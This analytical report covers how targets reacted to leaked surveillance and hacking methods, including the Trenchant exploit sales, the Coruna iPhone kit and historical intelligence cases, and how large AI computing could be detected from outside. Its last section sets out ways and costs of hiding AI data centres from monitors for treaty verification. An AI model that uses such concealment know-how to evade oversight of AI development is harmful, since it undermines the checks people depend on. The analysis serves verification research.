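Peter Williams secretly sold American hacking tools, much as Kampiles sold the KH-11 manual. He was an executive and later general manager at Trenchant, which makes exploits for the US government and its allies. According to Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*, he approached Operation Zero, a broker in St Petersburg, in April 2022 and agreed to sell a first exploit for about $240,000. A December 2023 contract promised him $2 million for another. Trenchant did not learn that a foreign broker had some of its software until October 2024, 30 months after the first approach. It let Williams oversee the internal inquiry, and he made another sale in June 2025 while the FBI was investigating.

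A judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison on 24 February 2026. He had admitted stealing eight components and costing his employer $35 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. His lawyer complained that the defense had too little chance to question the company's account of the damage, part of which the court heard in private.

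Under the contracts, Operation Zero generally paid an initial sum once it had confirmed that an exploit worked, and more if it kept working. In one deal, Williams agreed to provide at least three months of support at $10,000 a month. For the last exploit, he was to get $300,000 initially and two later payments of $100,000, the second due about three months after the sale. The buyer evidently thought a patch might make the exploit useless within months.

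According to The Record's *US sanctions Russian exploit broker for buying cyber tools*, Operation Zero advertised to customers outside NATO, including foreign intelligence agencies. The US Treasury found that Operation Zero had resold the stolen tools to "at least one unauthorized user", in a statement quoted by MeriTalk. Williams noticed a South Korean broker using code he had sold.

How quickly vendors patched the flaws in the Trenchant case, and how quickly users installed the patches, is unknown. The court records do not name the flaws or the affected products, and it is not public whether anyone warned the vendors. A warning would have protected everyone, but it would also have made the tools useless to Trenchant's legitimate customers.

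### An iPhone kit with three kinds of user

Coruna is a set of 23 exploits for iPhones running software versions released between September 2019 and December 2023. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traced it through three users in 2025. In February, a customer of a commercial surveillance company was using parts of it against chosen individuals. That summer, a suspected Russian espionage group placed it on hacked Ukrainian websites. By the end of the year, criminals operating from China had put it on many fake finance sites, where it stole cryptocurrency from anyone who visited with a vulnerable iPhone.

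Google does not know how the kit spread, but suspects a market in second-hand exploits. *Coruna Executive Summary* (2026), by the phone security company iVerify, attributes the kit to the United States and its spread to a later leak or theft. Kaspersky (2026) concluded that Coruna's core exploits had the same author as those in Operation Triangulation, a campaign it found on its own employees' iPhones in 2023. This supports an American origin because Russia's security service blamed that campaign on the United States, though Kaspersky did not. The kit's comments are in native English, which fits an American origin but does not prove one. Williams's sales overlap with Coruna's spread, but the court records do not identify what he sold, so they cannot establish a connection.

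Kaspersky exposed Triangulation on 1 June 2023, and Apple patched one of the main flaws it exploited 20 days later. According to Kaspersky, the makers of the Coruna kit developed two of its five core exploits after the exposure. They lost the use of individual flaws but kept the surrounding software and could fit new exploits into it.

Apple had patched its newer software against Coruna long before Google caught it. The exploit that Google captured in February 2025 used a flaw that Apple had patched in January 2024. Owners of older phones waited longer. Apple's *About the security content of iOS 16.7.15 and iPadOS 16.7.15* (2026) records that one fix, first released on 11 December 2023, did not reach the iPhone 8 and iPhone X, which cannot run the newer software, until 11 March 2026. That was 27 months after the first release and eight days after Google published its findings, so the publicity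 seems to have prompted Apple to act quickly.

The attacks continued. *MoldyRoost* (Roshan and Stein, 2026) linked more than 480 advertising domains to a criminal operation that served four hacking kits, including Coruna and the newer DarkSword, between May and November 2026. The operation had targets in more than 47 countries. Its software checked the version on each phone and chose a kit to match, and a note in the code described one kit as filling the gap left by Coruna.

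On 16 November 2026, other attackers served Coruna and DarkSword through the websites of 178 organisations, including the BBC and CNN (Helme, 2026, *World's Largest Brands Infected With Malware Via Optimizely*). They had broken into Optimizely, whose code many sites load to test new features. They appear to have made little money from the attack. Helme's company estimated that they took about $7,500 in cryptocurrency, plus an unknown number of card details (Krebs, 2026, *Attackers Used Optimizely to A/B Test Malware on Top Websites*).

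Researchers cannot scan the internet for vulnerable iPhones as they did for Windows machines, so the 2026 figures count the websites that delivered the exploits. The number of infected phones is uncertain, but criminals probably would not have kept paying for advertisements if most phones had been safe.

App makers have begun trying to get users to update sooner. On 30 November 2026 WhatsApp announced that over the coming weeks it would require everyone with a vulnerable iPhone to update. The Hacker News' *WhatsApp to Force iPhone Users to Update iOS as Website-Based Malware Attacks* (2026) gives Coruna and DarkSword as the likely reason, though WhatsApp did not name them. Owners who ignore a warning from Apple may well update to avoid losing access to their messages.

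### The effect of AI

AI has probably sped up parts of an attack, but these cases do not show by how much. Google Threat Intelligence Group noticed comments in the criminals' additions to Coruna that looked like a language model's writing. During the Optimizely attack, the criminals rebuilt their malicious code 26 times in a day, and Helme told Krebs that AI had removed the difficulty of writing such scripts. Both examples concern the code that steals data after a break-in. The iPhone exploits were already old, so their reuse cannot show whether AI shortened the time from disclosure to a first attack.

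That time was also falling before AI could do much of the work. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, calculated that the average gap between a patch and the first known attack on the flaw shrank from 63 days in 2018–19 to five days in 2023. The average excludes flaws that were never attacked and those attacked before a patch existed. An even shorter gap in 2026 could be partly a continuation of this trend.

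In August 2025, AI systems in a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, took about 45 minutes on average to deal with a planted flaw. But vendors still have to test a patch and release it for each version of a product. In October 2026, Apple fixed 286 flaws in a single round of updates and gave older iPhones the fix for a flaw that attackers were already using (Kovacs, 2026, *iOS, macOS 27.2 Patch 286 Bugs*). Writing patches faster would have done little for iPhone 8 owners, because the fix they needed had existed for more than two years.

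### Attacks on the makers' own side

The KH-11 manual helped the Soviet Union hide its weapons, but nobody could use it to photograph the United States. A stolen exploit gives the thief the capability itself, and it works against everyone who runs the same software. NotPetya, which the American and British governments blamed on Russia's military, shut down computers at the American drug company Merck. WannaCry, which the same governments blamed on North Korea, disrupted hospitals in Britain, one of the NSA's closest partners.

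Because others can reuse a leaked hacking tool, its maker has a reason to want defenses against it. The NSA apparently helped Microsoft disable EternalBlue after using it for more than five years, whereas the United States would never have helped the Soviet army hide its missile launchers. A warning works only if the maker knows of the theft and users install the patch. Rocky Cole of iVerify called the Coruna kit a possible "EternalBlue moment", according to CyberScoop (2026). If his company is right about the kit's origin, the criminals who attacked visitors to CNN's website in November 2026 were using exploits that the American government had paid for.

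## What explains why some exposed methods failed in weeks and others lasted for years?

The burden of the countermeasure explains most of the difference, counting both the work of everyone who has to change something and what the target reveals by reacting. Targets stopped using a telephone or a cipher within days, but took years to alter missiles or act against a supplier of cipher machines.

The table lists the best documented cases. Its last column rates the evidence that the leak caused the change.

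| Method exposed | Compromise | First recorded change | What changed | Confidence in the link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin cable tap | Mid-1950s, before digging began | April 1956 (11 months after recording started) | Soviet troops dug up the tap | High |
| Rhyolite signals satellites | April 1975 | Mid-1977 to July 1978 (26 to 39 months) | The Soviets encrypted more telemetry | Low |
| KH-11 camera satellite | February–March 1978 | By November 1978 (under nine months) | The Soviets hid some mobile weapons during passes | Moderate |
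| Okhotsk cable tap | January 1980 | 1981 (one to two years) | Soviet ships gathered over the cable | High |
| Bugs in the US embassy in Moscow | August 1983 | May 1984 (nine months) | The NSA began replacing machines | High |
| Libyan cables | 14 April 1986 | 18 April 1986 (four days) | Some posts stopped sending enciphered messages | High |
| Rigged Crypto AG machines | April 1986 | March 1992 (almost six years) | Iran arrested a company salesman | Moderate |
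| Bin Laden's satellite phone | August 1998 | August 1998 (days at most) | He stopped using the phone | Low |
| An al-Qaeda channel | 4 August 2013 | By end of September 2013 (under eight weeks) | Traffic fell sharply | Moderate |
| Yahoo's private links | 30 October 2013 | 18 November 2013 (19 days) | Yahoo announced that it would encrypt them | High |
| EternalBlue | January 2017 | 14 March 2017 (two months) | Microsoft released a patch | High |
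| CIA exploit for Cisco switches | 7 March 2017 | 17 March 2017 (ten days) | Cisco told customers to turn off a feature | High |

A target's first response seldom made a method useless. The KH-11 satellite could still count silos, and EternalBlue still worked on unpatched machines two years after the patch. An explanation therefore has to cover how useful a method remains after the target reacts, as well as how soon the target reacts.

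### When hiding is worth the trouble

A target that has understood a leak has reason to act when

(value of hiding) × (fall in the chance of being seen) > (cost of the countermeasure) + (cost of revealing what it knows)

The last term includes the risk to a spy and the loss of a channel that the target could have used for deception. Here are three made-up examples, each with a secret worth 10 units:

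- A mobile missile left in the open has a 60 per cent chance of appearing in a photograph, and a shed cuts that to 10 per cent. The gain is 10 × 0.5 = 5 units. Moving the launcher costs 1 unit and revealing the knowledge costs 1, so the army hides it.
- A silo has already appeared in photographs taken during its construction. A roof would cut the chance that the watcher counts it from 100 to 95 per cent, a gain of 0.5 units. The roof costs 4, so the army leaves the silo alone.
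- A missile's radio link has a 90 per cent chance of giving its readings away, and encryption cuts that to 10 per cent, a gain of 8 units. Refitting a missile already in service costs 7 units and revealing the knowledge costs 2, so the designers leave the link as it is. On a missile still at the design stage the equipment costs only 3, and they encrypt.

The radio example resembles what happened in the 1980s, when the heavier Soviet encryption came with newer missiles.

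The army should instead leave the launcher outside if moving it would expose a source worth 4 units or more. The KGB made a similar choice when it let the Berlin tunnel operate to protect a spy, and the Soviet army bore most of the harm. The rule assumes that whoever decides also bears all the harm, which is often untrue in large governments.

How much a countermeasure lowers the chance of being seen also depends on the watcher's other methods. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, an article on nuclear strategy, concludes that the United States tracked Soviet submarines and mobile missiles much better than most scholars have assumed. If so, a shed that blocked one satellite's view may have protected the Soviet army less than it expected.

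### When to use a method that may not survive

The watcher has a similar problem, because using a method can expose it. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, modelled the choice for a state that holds a way into a rival's computers. They describe such a resource by two probabilities:

- Stealth, S, is the chance that the resource will still work next year if its owner uses it now.
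- Persistence, P, is the chance that it will still work next year if its owner does not use it.

The owner knows what is at stake today but only the likelihood of different stakes in future. Its best policy is to set a threshold, T, and use the resource whenever the stakes, s, reach it. Let G be the average gain from a use under that policy, and let w be the discount rate, the present worth of one unit of gain a year from now. The value of the resource, V, is then

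V = Pr(s ≥ T) × (G + wSV) + (1 − Pr(s ≥ T)) × wPV

The first part covers years in which the owner uses the resource, and the second covers years in which it waits. Solving for V gives

V = Pr(s ≥ T) × G / [1 − wP + Pr(s ≥ T) × w(P − S)]

Suppose the roll of a die sets each year's stakes at 1 to 6, with w = 0.9, P = 0.8 and S = 0.4. With a threshold of 3, the owner acts in four years out of six and gains 4.5 on average:

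V = (4/6 × 4.5) / [1 − 0.72 + 4/6 × 0.9 × 0.4] = 3 / 0.52 = 5.77

This is the best the owner can do. Waiting for a 6 gives only 2.94, because there is an even chance the resource will be lost before it is used. Acting every year gives 5.47. A threshold of 2 gives 5.75, so a small misjudgement makes almost no difference here.

A watcher should be more patient with a method when its Persistence is high, and use it more often when its Stealth is high. A leak lowers Persistence, so a watcher that learns of a leak should use the method more freely while it lasts. In Axelrod and Iliev's figures, where Stealth is always half of Persistence, the best threshold for using a method is 4 when Persistence is 1, and falls to 1 when Persistence is 0.4.

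The model also applies to satellites, but taking another photograph reveals nothing, so a camera's Stealth equals its Persistence, P − S is zero, and the best policy is to photograph everything. The risk comes from acting on the pictures or intercepts in public. When President Reagan described the Libyan cables on television, he used them in a way that had very low Stealth, which made sense only if the stakes that April were unusually high.

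Axelrod and Iliev give an example from trade. In September 2010, after Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler, China abruptly halted exports of rare earths, the metals that electronics makers need. China supplied 97 per cent of the world's exports at the time, and Japan released the captain within three days. But Japan, the United States and others then invested in production elsewhere. Axelrod and Iliev think China should have saved such long-lasting leverage for a bigger dispute.

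Their other cases are less persuasive as tests. They say Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, had low Persistence because it needed four unpatched flaws, and good Stealth because it went undetected for 17 months. Its makers could not have known in advance how long it would go undetected. The model also treats a resource as either working or useless, whereas the KH-11 lost some mobile targets but could still watch the silos. They acknowledge that the rival in the model has no strategy of its own.

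### When states reveal a method themselves

Governments sometimes expose a method on purpose. Green and Long argue in *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020) that a state is more likely to do this when it could duplicate the capability and doubts that its rival can counter it. In a 2021 International Security podcast, *Concealing and revealing clandestine military capabilities*, Austin Long described the four combinations of these two factors. States hide a unique capability that the rival could easily counter. They can safely reveal one of several similar capabilities if the rival would need a long time to fix the weakness. The two mixed combinations are harder to judge.

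An earlier article, *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017), gives two contrasting examples. According to East German intelligence, the United States developed a programme called CANOPY WING in the early 1980s to disrupt Soviet military command. The United States kept it secret from Moscow, apparently because the Soviets could have fixed the weakness it exploited fairly easily. But after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration published intercepted voice messages from Soviet air defences to show that Moscow was lying. It could risk this because it had other sources, and because the air defence forces were slow, powerful and likely to resist an expensive overhaul of their radios.

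In the 1960s the United States kept its ability to track Soviet missile submarines very secret. A spy ring led by John Walker of the US Navy then revealed it to the Soviets, who began keeping the submarines near home, where they could protect them, and arming them with longer-range missiles. By the 1980s the Americans had regained some of that ability and discussed it openly, because they thought the Soviets would struggle to build quiet submarines even if they knew how the tracking worked.

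The Walker spy ring may not fully explain the Soviet change. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, attributes it to better missiles, improved Western tracking and a long-standing Soviet preference for defence. A longer-range missile also takes years to design, so its development may have begun before Moscow understood what Walker had sold.

A state can also reveal what a capability does while hiding how it works. Holmes recommends this, and the United States apparently did it with stealth aircraft, which are hard to see on radar. It let the Soviets learn that the aircraft worked but fed them false technical information. In 1988 the CIA reported no evidence of a Soviet system to counter them, according to Green and Long. That is weak evidence that the deception succeeded, since the aircraft were difficult to detect even for engineers with accurate information.

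### How long cyber weapons last

Smeets argues in *A Matter of Time* that how long a cyber weapon stays effective depends on the attacker and the defender as well as the technology. The technical factors include the type of flaw, the attacker's means of access, and the payload, which is the code that does the damage.

The best data on flaws do not show that the type of flaw has much effect on how long an exploit lasts. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) examined a private collection of more than 200 exploits for flaws that had no patch when the owners found them. The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average, but a quarter lasted no more than about a year and a half and another quarter lasted more than 9.5 years. No characteristic of the flaws predicted which exploits would last, although the 127 exploits in that part of the analysis may have been too few to reveal a modest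 difference.

These figures measure how long exploits lasted before a leak, and they may be too high. An exploit seller named Brown, quoted in Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, put the average closer to one year. Ablon and Bogart also found that outsiders discovered only about 5.7 per cent of a stockpile in a year. But Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that they counted only flaws that became public, and a rival intelligence service that finds a flaw will usually keep quiet, as the Chinese group APT31 did with its copy of an American exploit.

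AI may since have shortened the time that secret exploits keep working. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave selected American firms early access to a model that is very good at finding software flaws. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) found that these firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to Chinese and Russian firms without access. The share that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, but the number exploited did not change. Doubling the disclosures would by itself halve the share, so most of the extra flaws were probably ones that no attacker was using. It is unclear how many secret stockpiles lost an exploit.

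There is better evidence that defenders and attackers affect how long a method lasts. RAND found that makers issue minor updates every 20 days on average for mobile phones but every 178 days for industrial control systems, so a leaked flaw in a factory may stay open much longer. It estimated that keeping at least five cyber weapons working for five years would cost $125 million to $375 million. Attackers can also keep using an exploit after the flaw becomes public, as China does, according to the Atlantic Council. *Cyber Warfare* adds that an attacker can update a weapon's modules after deploying it, which is roughly how the makers of the Coruna iPhone kit kept it working after losing individual flaws.

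### Which causes fit the cases

The difficulty of countering each method fits the recorded lags best. Libya's order took four days and Cisco's advice to customers took ten, and neither needed new equipment. Encrypting telemetry did need new equipment, and the Soviets took more than two years to do it, if they were reacting to the leak at all. The cable taps fit only if difficulty includes more than equipment. Soldiers could have dug up the Berlin tap in a day, but that would have endangered George Blake. The Soviet navy had to find the Okhotsk tap before it could remove it.

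How long a method keeps working depends largely on whether the signal is a by-product of the activity being watched. Engineers choose to transmit telemetry and can encrypt it or record it on board instead. A silo needs a large hole in the ground, and a submarine's machinery makes noise, so the target cannot remove these traces without giving up the activity or redesigning it. The Soviets still made submarine noise less useful by moving the boats to waters that American listeners could not easily enter, but they had no similar way to keep satellites away from silos.

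New information helps to explain why the targets reacted in the KH-11 and Yahoo cases, since both had thought they were safe. By contrast, vague press reports about the National Reconnaissance Office prompted no known Soviet response. But targets also ignored risks they knew about. Bin Laden was still using his phone in August 1998, more than two years after a missile killed a Chechen leader who was using one. Importers of rare earths knew how much they depended on China. Both seem to have acted only after an event made the danger immediate.

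The need for confirmation probably did little to slow adaptation. Soviet crews hid weapons from the KH-11 before anyone published its photographs. Iran may be an exception, because it suspected its cipher machines for years without knowing how anyone was reading Libya's cables.

Some large organisations adapted quickly. The Soviet Union had a nationwide system for hiding from satellites and added HEXAGON to it at once. The number of separate owners who must act seems to matter more than size. Yahoo could encrypt its own links, but Microsoft's patch protected only the machines whose owners installed it. Discipline can also delay a response, since the KGB needed it to leave the Berlin tap alone.

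The effect of rules against concealment is hard to judge, because they applied only to the two satellite cases and still let the Soviets hide a good deal in both. The Soviets stopped encrypting telemetry after one American complaint, but only for a while.

Twelve cases are too few to separate the effects of six causes. Even if each cause were either present or absent, there would be 2⁶ = 64 combinations, most of them with no case. Libya and Iran offer the closest comparison, because they used the same make of cipher machine and heard the same speech. Libya reacted far sooner, but it had both more specific information and a cheaper countermeasure, so the comparison cannot show which mattered more.

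The decision rule has a similar weakness. Anyone who knows what a target did can pick costs and values that make the target's decision look sensible. A fair test would need estimates made before the target reacted, and hardly any are public.

### The cases that are missing

A historian can study a compromise only after someone reveals it. If a spy sold a method and the watcher never found out, the case is missing from the record, along with any deception that followed. Records of software attacks had a similar gap. *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (2013) describes a search of old security data that found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before anyone disclosed them. Nobody had previously known about such attacks on 11 of the 18.

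Gaps in the public record could make targets look more responsive than they are. An agency has good reason to keep quiet about a leaked method that still works, but may cite a method it has lost when it asks for tougher laws. Suppose that 100 methods leak and targets react to 40 of the leaks. If the public learns of half of those 40 but only a tenth of the other 60, it will know of 20 leaks with a reaction and 6 without. Targets will then seem to have reacted to 77 per cent of leaks, when they actually reacted to 40 per cent.

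Official disclosures bias the record the other way. If Green and Long are right, governments mostly reveal methods they expect to survive. President Carter's admission that the United States had photographic satellites fits this pattern, so the lack of apparent harm from it is poor evidence of what publishing the KH-11 manual would have done.

Records of recent disclosures also leave out slow responses that haven't happened yet. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026), an article on AI agents and EU cybersecurity law, reports that the median time from the disclosure of a flaw to its first known exploit fell from 771 days in 2018 to zero in 2025 and 2026. The data may overstate the fall, because they don't yet include a flaw disclosed in 2025 that nobody exploits until 2028. Ablon and Bogart could allow for this because their list included exploits that were still alive. An intelligence agency could analyse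 its own methods in the same way, but historians have no such list.

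## Which signs of large-scale AI computing can be seen from outside, and what would it cost to hide them?

A data centre with 100,000 AI chips would be hard to hide because it needs a large building, a lot of electricity and cooling equipment. If the same chips were spread over a thousand ordinary buildings, almost nothing would be visible from above, and a watcher would have to rely on chip sales records and people who know about the project. The main public tests of these detection methods have involved sites that nobody was trying to hide.

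Governments might want to monitor AI computing from outside to check each other's compliance with agreed limits, or to detect a state or company building capacity in secret. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that states may refuse to limit their own AI if they cannot trust others to do the same. Inspectors could check declared data centres from the inside, but they cannot inspect a data centre they do not know exists.

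On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including some chief executives, published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026) and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools. Any agreed pace would require a way to check that nobody was exceeding it.

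### The power and heat of 100,000 chips

Colossus, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, belongs to Elon Musk's company xAI. It has 200,000 chips and an expected capacity of 300 megawatts (MW), according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. That is 1.5 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the supporting equipment. At the same rate, 100,000 chips would draw

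100,000 × 1.5 kW = 150,000 kW = 150 MW

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a similar figure, about 130 MW for 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

Nearly all of this power leaves the site as heat, because computers store almost no energy and do almost no mechanical work. Removing the heat entirely by evaporating water, which absorbs about 2.4 megajoules per kilogram, would take 150 / 2.4 = 62.5 kilograms of water a second, or 5,400 tonnes a day. An operator can release the heat into the air, a river or the sea, but can reduce it only by computing less or buying more efficient chips.

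Chips are quickly becoming more energy-efficient. Researchers compare them in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. In *Google Omaha*, an entry in its map of data centres, the non-profit research institute Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that a Nebraska site had 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 MW for the computers alone. Epoch AI expects the site to have 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028. The power needed for 100,000 H100-equivalents would fall from about 119 MW to 44 MW. A limit on computing power will therefore become harder to check by looking for large power supplies.

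Spreading the chips over many sites leaves the total power draw at 150 MW but changes what each site looks like. The last column of this table draws on *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which assumes that each chip uses slightly less power, 1 kilowatt.

| Number of sites | Chips at each | Power at each | Cooling equipment outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 150 MW | Large arrays of cooling towers or chillers |
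| 10 | 10,000 | 15 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on a building of that size |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1.5 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.15 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container |

The smaller sites also have more lookalikes. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim that the world had 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. A site drawing 0.15 MW would also resemble millions of mid-sized commercial buildings.

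Spreading the chips across many sites gives the watcher more chances to find something. The same calculation applies to unpatched machines on a network. With 100 sites, the operator would have to keep the risk at each below about 0.1 per cent to keep the chance of any discovery below 10 per cent, if the risks are independent. But discovering one site would expose only a hundredth of the chips. The operator would also have to guard, staff and connect all 100 sites. Training one model across distant sites is harder because the chips exchange data more slowly, though newer training methods need less bandwidth.

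### Construction

Construction is the earliest visible sign. A large data centre usually takes 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, according to the Federation of American Scientists. A series of satellite images can show workers clearing the ground, laying foundations, putting up steel and adding the roof, cooling equipment and substations. Images of bare foundations may show how many rows of computers the building will hold.

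In its study, the federation checked this method on a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The builder, Khazna, announced on 15 October 2024 that work had begun, and an image from the day before showed disturbed ground and the outline of the site. On 21 April 2025 Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations, and the steel seemed to be nearing completion only in August. Khazna also promised to open the centre by the third quarter of 2025, but later gave December 2026 as the date for the first phase. The images were more reliable than the press releases, although Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures".

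Images are less useful for finding a data centre whose location is unknown, because the building may look like any other industrial shed. An operator who knew this could convert an existing building, which would save time but still require power and cooling. Going underground would hide much more, but it would require excavation and probably take longer. *Mechanisms to Verify* notes that watchers might still detect the digging but be unable to tell a data centre from another underground project.

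*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that underwater sites could support training with 100,000 H100-equivalents, but only under demanding conditions. Such a project would be easiest to catch during setup, because few factories make suitable pressure vessels and the ships that lay power cables broadcast their positions. Underground sites would be much easier to maintain.

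There is little public research on deliberate concealment, so any estimate of its cost is rough. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of the Omaha site at $9 billion. At the same cost per megawatt of computer power, a 150 MW site would cost about $5.7 billion. If concealment added a tenth to that, it would cost about $570 million, which a government that badly wanted secrecy might pay. Delay could be a stronger deterrent, because Epoch AI expects the computing power at Omaha to grow more than fourfold in about two years. A secret project that lost a year to tunnelling could fall well behind its open competitors.

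### Cooling equipment and heat

Analysts use cooling equipment to estimate how much power a data centre can draw. Epoch AI's researchers count and measure the cooling units and fans in satellite images, then enter the results in a model. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, the true cooling capacity can be as much as double or as little as half the estimate, because nobody can see how fast the fans are turning. For Colossus, the method gave a range of 200 to 500 MW, which includes the published figure of 300 MW but is too wide to check a precise limit.

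Cooling equipment is harder to see at some sites. Water-cooled chillers usually stand indoors, and some of Amazon's designs have no clear cooling signature. An operator could also choose a large building, where cooling towers look normal. Koopmanschap and Barten report that 43 per cent of American commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones. A data centre with 10,000 chips needs only about 2,000 square metres, so the operator would be paying for a lot of unused space. Using a larger building would add little delay if the operator planned it from the start, but moving the equipment later could mean shutting down the chips.

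Thermal images can show whether a site is running. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* claims that the company's 3.5-metre-resolution satellite images reveal when a data centre starts operating, often days or weeks before the public announcement. SatVu sells these images, so the claim needs an independent test. The Federation of American Scientists lists thermal imaging as a subject for future research.

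A thermal image records surface temperatures and does not directly measure the total heat leaving a building. An operator could lower those temperatures by mixing the heat into more air or water, but this would require more fans or pumps and more electricity. Deep water would hide the heat better, since thermal detection is unlikely to work on underwater sites except in very shallow or calm water. Soviet crews could shelter a missile launcher for the few minutes of a satellite pass. Shutting down a data centre for each pass would repeatedly interrupt its work, and the cooling equipment would still be visible outside.

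### Power supplies and permits

Substations and generators give a second estimate of a site's power. At Colossus, the federation's analyst compared a new substation with one of known capacity and inferred that the new one could supply about 150 MW. This matched the local utility's figure, but the utility had announced that figure five months before the satellite image was taken, so this was not a blind test.

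Utility records can reveal a data centre by its steady demand, which hardly falls at night. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have similar demand, so a power record can show that a site is large without showing what it does. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, enough for nearly 70 sites like the one in the example.

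An operator could keep a site out of the utility's records by generating its own power, but gas turbines need a fuel supply and their exhaust stacks show up in images. *Mechanisms to Verify* notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so a state with naval reactors might use one to power a hidden site. Building a reactor for the purpose would probably take years, and diverting an existing one would take it away from the navy.

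Building and environmental permits show what an operator has asked to build, sometimes before work begins, but the operator may build something else. xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus, but photographs from a chartered aeroplane in spring 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and in July it received approval for 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from October showed 12. For Colossus 2, a later data centre in Memphis, xAI put turbines across the state border in Mississippi, so a search of Tennessee's permits alone would have missed them.

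A state can keep its own permits secret immediately and at almost no cost. A private company would have to mislead officials or build illegally, and its neighbours might complain, as they did in Memphis. Permits are therefore much more useful for monitoring companies in open countries than for monitoring a government.

### Chip purchases and staff

Sales records can show how many chips an owner has, wherever the chips are. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced chips, and only three companies make the fast memory they need. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace all but about a million of the rest. That million is a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster, but it would be enough to fill ten sites of 100,000 chips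 each.

Smuggling can cause large errors in these records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, in violation of American export controls. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's computing power. Indictments and press investigations point to nearly 300,000 of these, and the rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling.

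An operator who knows about the records can buy through intermediaries, but will probably pay more, get smaller batches and wait longer. The watcher can respond with covert checks, but those can leak too. In August 2025 it became public that American authorities had secretly put tracking devices in some suspect chip shipments, according to OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*. Smugglers who learned of this could search for the devices, but they would have to search every shipment because the authorities had tagged only some. Buying in secret is also harder because a data centre needs many specialised components besides chips, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests using records from the suppliers of those components as well.

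People who work on a hidden site may reveal what satellite images cannot. Baker and colleagues treat whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence work as three of their six main layers of verification, and satellite images only as a supplement. How well these layers work depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. If 300 people know, and each independently has a 0.5 per cent chance of telling someone in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.995³⁰⁰, or 78 per cent. With 30 people it falls to 14 per cent.

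An operator can therefore reduce the risk by telling fewer people, but would have to do without some specialists and probably work more slowly. The calculation assumes that each person's chance of leaking is independent of the others', which may not be true in a state that threatens everyone on the project. Tips can also be false, so a watcher would want to check them against images or purchase records.

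### Sites that were not hiding

Epoch AI has done the largest public survey of AI data centres. Its researchers find sites through news, permits, company documents and existing databases, then use satellite images to confirm and measure them. By November 2025 their map covered about 15 per cent of the AI computing power that chip makers had delivered worldwide. The researchers were looking for the largest sites rather than trying to find them all, so this figure is not a detection rate. They acknowledge that they may miss obscure sites, and that the many data centres below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing power. They often cannot tell who is using a site, because the owner may rent it out under a secret contract.

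The Federation of American Scientists' study compares Epoch AI's images with company statements and permits, and shows that the images can catch a false claim about a known site. Its author had helped to annotate the images, so the study is not a fully independent check on Epoch AI's work. Heim and Pilz were more sceptical, arguing in late 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number or type of chips inside a building. The Colossus range of 200 to 500 MW partly supports them. Even an analyst who knew the exact power would need to know the chip model to work out the number of chips.

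Neither project tested whether analysts could find a disguised site. Khazna and xAI had publicised their data centres, so the analysts knew where to look and could check their own figures against published ones. A government hiding a data centre would withhold those figures and might publish false ones. A disguise can work for years, as it did for the Soviet command bunkers near Moscow. A fairer test would have one team disguise a site and another search for it without knowing the region or the date.

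### The chance of finding an undeclared site

The most specific published result comes from a program that Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten take 10 MW, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, as the point below which satellite detection may fail, but caution that this rests on a single analysis. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

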